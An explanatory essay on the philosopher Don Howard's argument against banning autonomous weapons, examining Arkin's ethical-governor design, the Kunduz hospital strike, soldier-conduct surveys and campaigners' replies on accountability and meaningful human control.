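# Don Howard on autonomous weapons and military robots

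## Who is Don Howard, and what is the dispute about autonomous weapons?

Don Howard is a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who opposes an international ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated them. He thinks such weapons could bring moral gains, mainly because a well-designed machine might break the laws of war less often than human soldiers do. He would regulate them through Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which most states have already accepted. It requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use.

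Howard objects to the ban itself, while some other opponents say only that it comes too early, before anyone knows what the weapons will be like. In *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022), his main statement on the subject, he asks whether a ban is the right way to go and replies, "I think not." He describes his aim as norms "short of a total ban", and an Article 36 review could still in principle rule out a particular weapon.

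### What an autonomous weapon is

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose work Howard builds on, calls a machine "autonomous" if it can pick out a target and attack it without further human help once someone has given it the task. He doesn't mean that the machine has free will or moral agency, as the word suggests in philosophy. A fairly simple machine can meet his definition. The Phalanx, a gun that warships carry to shoot down incoming missiles, meets it in automatic mode. The US Department of Defense uses a similar definition, which covers weapons that a supervising operator can override.

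Campaigners for a ban define these weapons differently. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) concerns weapons that would select and engage targets "without meaningful human control over individual attacks". People disagree about what makes control meaningful, so two people could agree on the facts about a weapon and still disagree about whether a ban should cover it.

A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous in either sense, because a person at a distant console watches through its cameras, chooses the target and decides to fire. A weapon is autonomous when nobody makes that choice of target for it. Howard's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (Dakota Digital Review, 2023), an adaptation of the 2022 article, points out that a drone's operator often watches the target for many minutes or even hours.

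Some weapons can operate either manually or autonomously. Howard's example is Brimstone, a British missile. In manual mode, the pilot or another operator selects the target and guides the missile to it. In autonomous mode, the pilot releases the missile, and its software identifies a target and triggers the strike. The only constraint then is the boundary of the field of fire.

Two duties from the laws of war (the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law) come up repeatedly in the dispute. One is distinction, which Howard calls "discrimination". It is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Related rules protect medical staff and buildings that display the red cross or red crescent, and fighters who are *hors de combat*, meaning they have surrendered or are too badly hurt to fight.

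The difficulty of distinction depends on the weapon's task. According to Dakota Digital Review, Brimstone needs only to tell one category of vehicle from another within its field of fire, such as a battle tank from a passenger car. A robot sentry at a checkpoint would need much finer discrimination, because a car that fails to stop might hold either an attacker or a frightened family.

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Attacking an ammunition truck on an empty road raises no difficulty, but if the truck is outside a crowded market, the attacker has to estimate how many civilians the blast would kill and weigh that against the military value of destroying the truck. A camera can help estimate the deaths, but the military value depends on things a camera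 can't show, such as how badly the enemy needs the ammunition and what the attacker's own side plans to do next. There is also no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. Judging proportionality is therefore hard for human commanders too, and it is a different kind of problem from recognising a tank.

### The campaign for a ban

In 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch called for a global ban on autonomous weapons, and in October of that year the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots formed to promote one. Sauer (2016), in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’*, dates the issue's rise on the UN's arms control agenda to 2013, when the Human Rights Council and the General Assembly's committee on disarmament discussed it.

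The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty under which states had already banned or restricted blinding lasers, land mines and some other weapons, became the main venue for the dispute. Campaigners hoped to add autonomous weapons to that list. States began with informal meetings of experts in Geneva in 2014 and had held three by late 2016. According to Horowitz, a political scientist, over a hundred countries and non-governmental organisations spent a week discussing the subject at the third meeting. A formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017, and the talks have continued since. Independent Catholic News' *The Neanderthal and the Terminator* reports that delegates were due in Geneva again in November 2026.

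In July 2015, between the second and third informal meetings, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, released an open letter. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Autonomous weapons, civilian safety, and regulation versus prohibition* quotes its call for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories warned of an arms race in military AI. Sauer counts more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers among them, and Howard puts the total in the tens of thousands, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. The word "offensive" excludes systems like the Phalanx that defend a ship or a city against incoming fire.

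In Dakota Digital Review, Howard describes the campaigners as retreating from a total ban to a ban on offensive weapons alone, and finally to a requirement of meaningful human control. But the 2015 demand for a ban on offensive weapons came from a different organisation, and its letter already contained the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch was still arguing for a pre-emptive ban in December 2016, eight months after the press release that Howard reads as a retreat. Howard himself concedes that talk of a ban continued to dominate the headlines. It seems fairer to say that different groups asked for different things at the same time, and that "meaningful human control" could define what a ban should cover as well as replace one.

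### Howard's route to the subject

Howard began in physics and later turned to weapons. According to his University of Notre Dame faculty profile, *Don Howard*, he received a first degree in physics in 1971 and a doctorate in 1979 from Boston University, where he specialised in the philosophy of physics. Much of his scholarly work is about Einstein and Bohr, and he was an editor on Einstein's collected papers.

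Howard also works on technology ethics. He directed Notre Dame's Reilly Center for Science, Technology, and Values, and he has taught courses on emerging weapons, robots, and the choices of the atomic scientists during the Second World War and the Cold War. He has also served as Secretary of the International Society for Military Ethics, according to Athenaeum Review's *Don Howard*.

Howard is neither a roboticist nor an international lawyer by training, and he relies heavily on Arkin for the engineering. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an international lawyer at his university, has reached the opposite conclusion. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, she draws on the natural law tradition, which combines legal and moral teaching, to argue for a ban, and she counts the Vatican among the ban's supporters.

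Howard was teaching both sides of the dispute within a year of the first call for a ban. The course page for Howard's *Robot Ethics* (2013) lists Arkin's "The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems" and Human Rights Watch's "Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots". It also lists a Pentagon advisory board's report on autonomy and a Vatican statement on drones.

Arkin's 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, persuaded Howard, who says in an interview with Saldana, *Don Howard on Robot Ethics*, that it changed his thinking on the morality of autonomous weapons. The interview is undated but probably dates from the early 2010s, because it gives the mileage of Google's driverless cars as a little over 300,000. Howard also states his test for any autonomous system most plainly there. All systems fail, he says, and what matters is whether they fail more often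 than people do, less often, or about as often.

In October 2016 Howard took up the broader question of machine morality in *Can Machines Become Moral?*, an essay for Big Questions Online. Its examples include weapons, self-driving cars and robots that help patients into the bath. His main point is that nobody can determine by reasoning alone what machines will be able to do. He recalls the philosopher Auguste Comte, who declared in the 1830s that science could never discover what the sun is made of, just as physicists were developing the spectroscopy that would do so. Some supporters of a ban say that robots cannot understand emotion, and Howard answers that they may turn out to be right, but only research can show it.

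Howard's 2017 syllabus for his course *Robot Ethics* assigns all twelve chapters of Arkin's book, followed by "In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons", the paper that became his 2022 article. He had therefore developed his case against a ban more than five years before the Notre Dame Journal on Emerging Technologies published it in November 2022. This helps explain why so much of the article responds to arguments the campaign made from 2012 to 2016. The word "virtuous" in the title refers to virtue ethics, which bases morality on stable good dispositions formed by practice. Howard hopes that engineers can train something similar into machines.

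The Dakota Digital Review adaptation came out on 21 February 2023. A webinar the next day, Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023), aimed to explore the moral gains that ban supporters overlook and to sketch a framework of norms built on existing law. In June, Howard was the guest on Manhattan Institute's *In Praise of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons, Part 1* (2023), a podcast by Mark Mills. He and Mills had earlier written an article urging a faster move to self-driving cars.

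Howard's most recent work on the subject is *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations* (Cole, Howard and colleagues, 2024), which covers the use of AI in intelligence gathering, command and control, and the operation of weapons. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) published it after a four-year project on military AI and virtue ethics. Its six authors contend that ethical use of AI brings military advantage, partly by holding alliances together. This differs from Howard's own argument, which compares the conduct of machines with that of soldiers, and it is hard to know how much of the joint argument to credit to him.

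PRIO's profile page, *Don Howard*, lists nothing newer, and a limited search found no statement by Howard on weapons from 2025 or 2026. Militaries increasingly use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight, according to Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Howard was writing about Ukraine in early 2023, so he saw the start of this trend, but his published views predate most of it.

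### "Apocalyptomania"

Howard also disagrees with people who fear that AI will destroy humanity, and this dispute overlaps with the first. In *Apocalyptomania*, an undated blog post, he answers a 2017 speech in which Musk told US state governors that AI is an "existential risk". He complains that worry about an imagined apocalypse distracts people from nearer problems, and he lists autonomous weapons first among these, ahead of predictive policing, unemployment and surveillance.

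Howard's argument in the post depends partly on the claim that companies were building AI for single tasks such as driving, translation or medical diagnosis, and that no one was trying to build a universal AI because the market did not want one. This is no longer true. The leading AI companies now say that general AI is their goal, and they sell general-purpose models that translate, write software and answer medical questions. Howard had dropped the claim by June 2023, when he wrote in *AI vs The Bomb* that developers do describe artificial general intelligence as their aim. He objects there that none of them knows what it means, because nobody can yet say what human intelligence consists of.

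He has another argument, about logic, which still holds after the change. If someone assigns an infinite loss to human extinction, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and it outweighs every benefit. But almost any innovation carries some minute chance of catastrophe, so the same reasoning would forbid almost all innovation. This is a sound objection to assigning infinite losses, but it does not apply to someone who treats the loss as very large but finite and thinks the probability is well above minute.

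The post is also in tension with the 2016 essay, in which Howard warned against betting on any claim that computers will never do some particular thing. In *Apocalyptomania* he again stresses how badly people forecast technology, citing a 1937 report for President Roosevelt that missed nuclear energy, radar and computers. He then forecasts that AI will stay specialised, but past failures to foresee breakthroughs are a poor reason to expect no more of them.

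Howard also sees benefits in autonomous machines. On the same blog he calls the fastest possible switch to driverless cars a moral imperative, because road accidents kill about 1.24 million people a year and impaired or careless drivers cause most of them. He reasons about autonomous weapons in much the same way, comparing them with human soldiers as he compares driverless cars with human drivers.

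The fear of a robot apocalypse matters less to the debate over a ban than Howard's framing suggests. Dakota Digital Academy's notice for his 2023 webinar gives two motives for wanting a ban: fear that autonomous weapons are a first step towards a robot apocalypse, and the belief that taking the decision to kill out of human hands is fundamentally immoral. Some supporters of a ban do fear AI more broadly; Musk and Hawking signed the 2015 letter and also warned about AI in general. But Human Rights Watch defines the weapons it wants to stop by the lack of human control over individual attacks, and a person can object to that without expecting machines to turn against people.

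## Why does Howard think machines could fight more ethically than soldiers?

Howard takes his argument from Arkin's 2009 book. Soldiers often commit war crimes, many of them because of fear, fatigue or anger, which machines don't feel. Howard writes in Dakota Digital Review that a machine need only perform better than the average human soldier. He considers parts of Arkin's particular robot design dated and advises readers to focus instead on how unreliable people are.

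A robot also has no life to protect. A soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may be right to shoot first, but a robot can wait and risk being destroyed. Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, adds that robots could carry sensors people lack, such as radar that penetrates walls, and could combine information from many sources faster than a person can. They could also monitor the soldiers around them and report violations.

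In his interview with Saldana, Howard gave a civilian example of human weakness, the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The pilots reacted to a brief technical fault with a series of errors, and 228 people died. Howard says the pilots were under stress and had more data than they could handle, and that an autopilot has neither problem. But the crash is weak evidence that a machine would have done better, because the autopilot had disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots to fly the plane.

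### What the 2006 survey found

Both men rely mainly on the Office of the U.S. Army Surgeon General's *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006) for evidence about soldiers' conduct. The team went to Iraq in the late summer of 2006 to study the mental health of American troops, and its questionnaire included questions on ethics. According to the Sun Journal, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered it.

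About 10% admitted mistreating noncombatants, meaning they had unnecessarily hit or kicked someone or damaged property. Most of the other ethics questions were about respondents' attitudes or what they would do in some situation. The figures below come from Arkin and the Associated Press (2007).

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
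| Would allow torture to gather important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needless damage to private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Seventeen percent agreed with treating all noncombatants as insurgents, and just under 10% said their unit changed the rules of engagement to complete the mission. At least 30% of Marines had insulted civilians, according to Gulf News' *US troops admit abuse*.

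Howard writes that the number of war crimes troops admitted, and the number they saw and did not report, are "staggering", but the survey figures, though disturbing, don't show that. The Fourth Geneva Convention's list of "grave breaches" includes wilful killing, torture, inhuman treatment and extensive, wanton destruction of property. Torture is plainly a war crime, but the respondents said they would allow it, not that they had done it. Hitting a civilian for no reason is unlawful, and a severe beating could count as inhuman treatment, but the survey's category also covers a single kick. Smashing one family's door without military need falls well short of extensive destruction, and an insult is usually lesser misconduct. Some of the admitted acts may have been war crimes, but most probably weren't, and none of those Arkin lists is a killing. The answers about reporting a comrade are hypothetical,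 so they don't measure how many crimes troops saw and did not report.

An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* made the opposite error, saying that the troops who had such thoughts did not act on them. That claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth who admitted mistreatment.

Howard's benchmark is the average soldier, but the Associated Press reports that the team chose units with the most exposure to combat. The results therefore probably look worse than the average for the whole force, although some people will have kept quiet about what they did.

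The survey gives some support to the idea that emotion causes misconduct, since angry troops were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*, soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a civilian. But heavy combat could produce both the anger and the misconduct. In *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), the Department of Defense told Congress that nobody had established that mental health problems lead to ethics violations. The Department thought it more likely that troops sometimes felt guilt or depression after things they had done in combat.

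The human conduct that machines would have to improve on can itself get better. When leaders in a US Army unit in Iraq later gave their soldiers ethics training, the share who reported damaging property needlessly fell from 13.6% to 5.0%. These figures are self-reported, though, and soldiers who have just had ethics training may be less willing to admit misconduct.

Arkin himself lists causes of war crimes that have little to do with soldiers' emotions, such as unclear orders, high turnover of commanders and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not avenge a dead friend, but it could still receive a bad order, and a commander who wants a high body count could give it looser rules. Howard concedes that another military could make "fire" the default. He proposes regulation in response, so the moral advantage he claims applies only to machines whose owners want them to obey the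 law.

### How Arkin's robot decides whether to fire

Howard describes an "Ethical Adaptor" that holds the relevant law and blocks the robot from firing unless an attack complies with all of it, but he names the wrong component. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) assign this function to the ethical governor. The adaptor operates after a strike.

The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. Arkin named it after the device that kept steam engines within safe limits. It works roughly like this:

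1. Before the mission, people load two kinds of rule. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Obligations, which require the robot to attack certain targets, come from the rules of engagement alone.
2. During the mission, the governor converts sensor readings, maps and intelligence into simple statements, such as that a target is inside the permitted zone or close to a medical facility.
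3. If the robot has identified the target with enough certainty, the governor compares the statements with the prohibitions. A single violation blocks the attack.
4. If the attack violates no prohibition, the governor looks for an obligation to attack. Without one, the robot still holds fire.
5. The governor then searches through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least civilian harm. If the harm is still too great for the target's military importance, the robot does not fire.

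If the level of certainty about a target is too low, the robot can move to get a better look. When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the reason to the operator.

"No fire" is therefore the default, as Howard says, but a robot that passes every check does fire, while soldiers sometimes don't. Arkin cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, in which 80% had the chance to fire at enemy positions but only 15% did. Historians have since challenged those figures. Arkin presents this reluctance as an obstacle to making soldiers effective, but it also spares lives, and his robot has no similar reluctance.

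The software does less in the fifth step than it appears to. Arkin's prototype uses a ranking of a target's military importance from one to five and looks up how much civilian harm is acceptable at each level, from none at level one to a high level at level five. People choose the ranking and fill in the table, so they have already made the hardest part of the proportionality judgement. In one simulated test, the software found a way to bomb a convoy that spared a nearby hospital and apartment building but might kill the people in a taxi.

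The adaptor handles mistakes. After a strike, the robot compares the harm it predicted with the harm that occurred, and adds to a running score that Arkin and colleagues call "guilt", though they don't claim that the robot feels anything. As the score rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first. If the score reaches a preset maximum, it loses all of them until a review after the mission. Operators can override the lockout if they explicitly take responsibility and submit to an outside review.

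In a worked example, a drone predicts no civilian harm from a bomb, but the bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The software calculates:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The maximum is 100. The 2 stands for the deaths themselves, the 50 for civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and the 25 for excess damage to buildings. The 0.75 reflects the mission's importance, and a more important mission gets a lower multiplier, which reduces the guilt. The two deaths add only 1.5 points, and nearly all the rest comes from exceeding the limits, so civilian deaths within the limits would hardly restrain the robot. Arkin and colleagues stress that the numbers are arbitrary placeholders, so this criticism applies more to the formula's structure than to its values.

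Howard's mix-up over names doesn't damage his argument much, but it hides that Arkin expected his robot to sometimes kill civilians by mistake and built a component for those cases. The whole design also assumes that the robot can identify targets accurately, which Arkin and colleagues said was beyond the state of the art in most situations at the time.

### Kunduz and the cemetery

Howard's main example is the American air attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015, which killed 42 people. He writes in Dakota Digital Review that a drone built on Arkin's model and given the same task "simply would not have fired at the hospital". Its rules would typically have included the hospital's coordinates as a no-fire area. It could also have recognised the large, high-contrast red cross or red crescent that hospitals often paint on their roofs.

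The official account makes this much less certain. General John Campbell, then the American commander in Afghanistan, presented the military inquiry's findings in November 2015. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the gunship's crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Their intended target was a different building, which Afghan forces believed the Taliban held. When the aircraft's targeting system pointed them to an open field, they looked for a nearby building that fitted the description and settled on the hospital. It was night, and they saw no sign of its protected status. Shortly before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, where staff had the no-strike list but didn't notice the match.

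A robot that took off without the list would not have had the coordinates either, and it would have had to find a marking on the roof in the dark. Arkin's design might still have prevented the attack. Engineers could keep the robot from arming until someone loaded the list, and a robot that couldn't match the building to its target with enough certainty should have held fire. Howard may be right about the outcome, but "simply" is too strong. Missing data, a mistaken identification and a missed check caused the disaster, and Campbell's account did not attribute it to anger or revenge. A basic program at headquarters that compared the target with the no-strike list could have caught the error without any autonomous weapon.

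Howard sees an "eerie similarity" between Kunduz and one of Arkin's simulated scenarios, in which a drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The drone's controller proposes an attack, but the governor blocks it because a rule forbids strikes near cultural landmarks. Arkin and colleagues based the scenario loosely on an event in July 2006, when an American drone photographed a large group of Taliban at a funeral in Afghanistan. The Americans held fire because their rules of engagement barred attacks on cemeteries. The simulated drone also held fire, which is useful evidence that engineers can put such a rule into software, but it can't show that machines would follow the rule more often than soldiers do.

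### A soldier with the same software

Howard compares an autonomous weapon with an unaided soldier, but a soldier could use the same software. The final report on Arkin's Army-funded project, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists warning military decision-makers about the ethical consequences of their actions as one of the aims. Howard also mentions that Arkin's robot would warn its operator of a possible war crime.

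This change keeps most of the machine's advantages. An operator can still use the extra sensors, the combined intelligence and an automatic check against the no-strike list. A remote operator is also in no physical danger, and so has no need to shoot first in self-defence.

People do ignore good information, as in Arkin's example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He blames the shootdown partly on "scenario fulfilment", the tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already believes. The crew believed the airliner was descending towards them even though the ship's computer correctly showed it climbing, so a warning might have failed too.

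A person could instead decide when to attack, while the governor software could only block the shot. This would stop an angry soldier from firing on a protected building and still let a reluctant one spare a lawful target. It seems to capture most of the moral benefit Howard wants. Full autonomy would still have an advantage where an enemy jams communications or events move too fast for a person, but those are mainly military reasons for it.

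Howard's comparison also relies on poorly matched evidence. The evidence about soldiers comes from a survey of real troops in a brutal war, while the evidence about machines comes from Arkin's simulations, in which the robot has already identified its target correctly. Neither Howard nor Arkin provides a fair test, which would compare error rates for autonomous weapons, unaided soldiers and assisted soldiers on similar missions.

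Behaving more ethically than the average soldier may also not be enough. In an opinion survey that Arkin ran for the same project, 66% of respondents wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. The typical respondent was a young, educated Western man with a positive attitude to robots, so the survey doesn't measure world opinion, though one might have expected that group to be lenient. A higher standard also makes practical sense because a software fault could affect every copy of a weapon on the same day, while one soldier's bad judgement affects that soldier's actions.

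### The drone operator and other gains

One of Howard's engineering students suggested another benefit. Critics of remotely piloted drones worry that killing through a screen dehumanises the operator, and the student said that, if so, the solution is to remove the operator.

Howard likes the irony but doubts the premise, because operators may watch a target for hours and see the target's family. Arkin worries more about distance, and writes of "numbed killing" by crews in Nevada. Howard says drone operators have extremely high rates of post-traumatic stress, citing a 2014 paper by Wayne Chappelle and colleagues. But that paper found that 4.3% of 1,084 US Air Force operators met the criteria, compared with 10 to 18% of troops returning from deployment. Sparing operators this harm is still worthwhile, but by these figures they aren't unusually traumatized.

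Howard also suggests that autonomous weapons could make it easier to intervene against genocide, reduce the risk to a country's own troops and protect aid convoys. He gives these ideas only a few lines. Escorting convoys is an attractive use because it is defensive, but a robot escort would need to distinguish combatants from civilians as finely as a robot sentry at a checkpoint.

### Can a machine learn to be good?

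Howard differs from Arkin on how to make a machine ethical. He accepts the objections that nobody can write a rule for every situation, and that people can't calculate benefits and harms when they can't foresee all the consequences. Arkin's rules are what the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen call a top-down approach. Howard wants to add a bottom-up approach, in which a machine learns habits of moral response from examples, much as children do.

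Howard has in mind neural networks, which are webs of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken during training. In Big Questions Online, he compares this training to the practice that forms character in virtue ethics.

Howard developed the proposal with the philosopher Ioan Muntean in a 2017 chapter, "Artificial Moral Cognition". Their model learns moral patterns from data about how people behave instead of following a set of rules. It combines neural networks with evolutionary computation, which generates many variants of a network and keeps the more successful ones. Their example, a lifeboat that can't hold everyone, is very different from combat.

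Howard's case starts from the claim that soldiers behave badly, so a weapon that learned from typical soldiers would learn the wrong habits. Someone would have to select good examples for it to learn from, presumably using the laws of war. Examples will also be scarcest for unforeseen situations that the rules don't cover, which is where Howard wants machines to rely on learning.

Howard reports in Dakota Digital Review that Arkin objects to the whole approach. Arkin thinks a moral machine must at least be able to justify its choices, and a learned network is a "black box" that can't reconstruct its reasons. Its operator also can't reliably predict what it will do.

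Howard replies that people are black boxes too, because we can't be sure what another person will decide, and people mostly act from habit and give reasons afterwards. He sees no reason to demand more of robots, and he expects research on explainable AI to enable robots to give similar explanations.

I don't think this reply works well for weapons.

Arkin's robot was attractive because it would follow the law more dependably than a person, and a robot as unpredictable as a person loses part of that advantage. People also have long experience of judging other people, and armies can train, supervise and punish them. Howard himself says in Big Questions Online that a machine is just a machine, and that nobody can yet hold one responsible for what it does. An explanation given afterwards may also be plausible but untrue, which makes it of little use to investigators who need to know why a weapon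 hit a hospital.

Other critics ask whose morality the machine should learn. Howard values moral diversity among robots as he does among people, and would let a Saudi health-care robot follow different customs from an American one. For weapons, he relies on the broad international agreement behind the laws of war. That is reasonable, but it means written rules would determine most of what a weapon may do, and learned habits would matter mainly where the law leaves room for judgement.

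Howard expects future machines to combine both approaches, and Arkin's governor suggests how. It can check a proposed attack whether the proposal came from rules or a neural network. A learned system could then reject attacks that the rules allow, while the governor blocked any that they forbid. This would limit the damage from bad habits, but it wouldn't remove the black box, because the governor relies on the robot's perception to identify the target. If a neural network misidentifies the target, the mistake can get past every rule.

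## How does Howard answer the arguments for a ban, and how do campaigners reply?

### Telling civilians from combatants

Arkin's robot needs only coordinates to obey a no-fire area, but elsewhere it has to identify the target correctly. Campaigners attacked this weakness from the start. *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, imagines a mother who runs shouting towards her two children because they are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot, even with a perfect copy of the laws of war in its memory, might register only a person running and two armed figures.

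Howard replies in Dakota Digital Review that only research can settle what machines can distinguish, and that the difficulty depends on the setting. For instance, he considers the problem of finding a red cross or red crescent "easily solved".

Developments since 2012 mostly support Howard's view of the research. Computer vision has improved enormously, and some opponents of these weapons never thought the problem was insoluble. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, published by ICRAC, a group of academics who campaign for robot arms control, accepts that a machine might sometimes discriminate as well as a person, or better. The red cross is a poor example, though. A machine can be programmed not to fire when it detects the emblem, but a missing emblem doesn't make a target lawful, and nearly all civilians, including the mother in the 2012 example, wear no such sign for a camera to detect.

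Campaigners also dispute what should happen while the research goes on. In its 2018 report on the legal principle called the Martens Clause, Human Rights Watch rejects a "wait-and-see approach" and argues that high stakes justify acting before the science is certain, as states did when they pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) puts the burden on campaigners, because they are asking governments to give up a technology that could transform warfare. Howard's point that the question is empirical doesn't settle this, since it counts equally against declaring the machines incapable and against fielding them before someone has shown that they work.

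Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer support a ban, but in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* they say campaigners should rely less on the objection that these weapons can't distinguish civilians from combatants. They think better technology could answer this objection, and that the objection also implies machines may freely kill combatants as long as civilians are safe.

### Compassion

Howard's lecture slides *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13* (2021) reduce the 2012 call for a ban to a three-line "core argument": morality requires emotion, computers cannot feel emotion, and therefore nobody can allow computers to make ethical decisions. The slides accompany a book by Wendell Wallach, so the wording may come partly from him.

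Howard doubts both premises. In Big Questions Online, he notes that Plato and Kant thought emotion clouds moral reasoning. He treats the emotional capacity of future machines as a question for engineers to answer.

The reconstruction isn't fair to Human Rights Watch. Announcing the report, Human Rights Watch (2012) said that the weapons would lack human qualities that restrain the killing of civilians, and it added a separate argument about accountability. The 2018 report lists compassion and empathy, but also legal and ethical judgement and what it calls an innate resistance to killing. These are claims about what stops people from killing. Someone can accept them and still think that an emotionless being could reason well about ethics.

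*Losing Humanity* also warned that a dictator could use robots against his own population without fearing that they would refuse orders. Soldiers sometimes do refuse, and regimes have fallen because of it. Better target recognition would not solve this problem, and neither would Arkin's governor if the dictator wrote its rules. The argument has become more important to the campaign because Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) expects police forces, as well as armies, to use autonomous weapons.

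Howard's reply is a good one for the ordinary battlefield, where emotion also causes atrocities. Whether fear and anger kill more people than mercy saves is a factual question. The Iraq survey can't settle it, because troops were asked about mistreating people and not about the times they held back. Lim (2019) goes further than Howard and gives at least four reasons why the capacity for emotion cannot be the morally relevant difference between people and autonomous weapons.

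### Who answers for a mistake

War crimes law deters people by threatening to punish them. Human Rights Watch argues that if a robot causes harm nobody foresaw, holding someone responsible will be difficult, which will weaken the deterrent.

In the comments under Howard's 2016 essay, a computer scientist asked what it could mean to punish a robot. Howard answered that until machines earn something like human status, "a machine is just a machine", and the real problem is deciding which of the people involved to hold responsible. He called this easy in principle. Depending on the case, the law could hold the designer, manufacturer, retailer, owner or user responsible, as product liability law already does. He granted that different laws govern weapons but thought similar principles would apply. He also cited Volvo, which had promised to accept liability for crashes in its self-driving cars.

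The comparison with product liability omits important differences. Product liability mostly compensates victims, often without requiring proof that anyone meant harm. A war crimes conviction normally requires intent or something close to it, and a commander who deploys an approved weapon in good faith has no such intent when it hits a school. Civil claims would be hard too, because American law largely shields contractors who build weapons to government-approved specifications. An Afghan family would therefore be in a much worse position to sue than a Volvo owner.

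Howard's comments in the same discussion make liability harder to establish. He tells one commenter that learning machines will have "discretionary moral authority", since no designer scripts their choices in advance, and tells another that variation in their behaviour should be a design objective. Product liability usually depends on finding a defect. If engineers intend a machine to make its own varying judgements, a court will struggle to decide whether a bad judgement is a defect or the product working as designed.

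Still, campaigners compare robots with an idealised system of human accountability. The US military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz hospital attack but prosecuted none, because its investigators concluded that the attack was unintentional. The gap that campaigners describe is real, but it covers only individual criminal guilt and already exists for honest mistakes by people. A state remains liable under Additional Protocol I for violations by its armed forces, whatever weapon they use.

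### "Offensive" weapons

The ban proposed in the 2015 open letter would cover only offensive autonomous weapons. In his slides, Howard responds by asking how we distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The page for Howard's 2017 course, *PHIL 20632 Robot Ethics, Spring 2017*, lists several weapons that are hard to classify as defensive or offensive. Samsung's SGR-1 is a sentry robot for guarding a border, which sounds defensive, but it shoots people. Howard's robot escort for aid convoys raises the same problem. Israel's Harpy drone attacks by circling until it detects a radar and then diving into it, but an air force may need to destroy the radar to protect its own pilots.

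Supporters of the letter answered with examples instead of a definition. The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* exempts defensive systems such as the Phalanx. In Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), Asaro, a philosopher and long-standing campaigner, says campaigners aren't trying to ban missile defences, because these systems shoot at missiles and not at people, vehicles or buildings. By that test, a ban would cover the SGR-1 but not the Phalanx. His answer is better because an inspector can check what a weapon is built to hit far more easily than whether its owner's purposes are defensive.

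### Meaningful human control

Howard calls this concept "muddled" and adds "whatever that might mean" when he mentions it. He has some independent support from the law professor Smith (2017), who thinks the phrase appeals to people partly because it is "substantively ambiguous", since "control" has so many meanings. But Smith also says that people can give the term a specific meaning, and supporters had tried to.

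The most developed attempt came from Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, in a briefing paper for the April 2016 meeting in Geneva, the same month as the press release in which Howard detects a retreat. Moyes worked for Article 36, a British organisation that takes its name from the provision Howard wants to build on. For Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, control has four elements:

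- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, how the weapon works and the place where it will operate.
- A person exercises judgement at the right time and can intervene in time.
- Someone is accountable, to a certain standard.

This is specific enough to sort some cases. A pilot who releases a Brimstone missile over a road that holds only enemy tanks may well have meaningful control, even though the missile picks the tank. The operator of a drone that hunts over a city for three days lacks it, because the operator's information about who is down there goes out of date within hours. A person who presses a button whenever a screen recommends it also lacks meaningful control, and this case matters because it would satisfy a formal rule requiring human approval.

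The definition doesn't say how reliable the weapon must be or how long it may search. If missing thresholds like these make a standard muddled, Howard's own plan is muddled too, because he leaves it to a group of experts to specify how well a weapon must discriminate.

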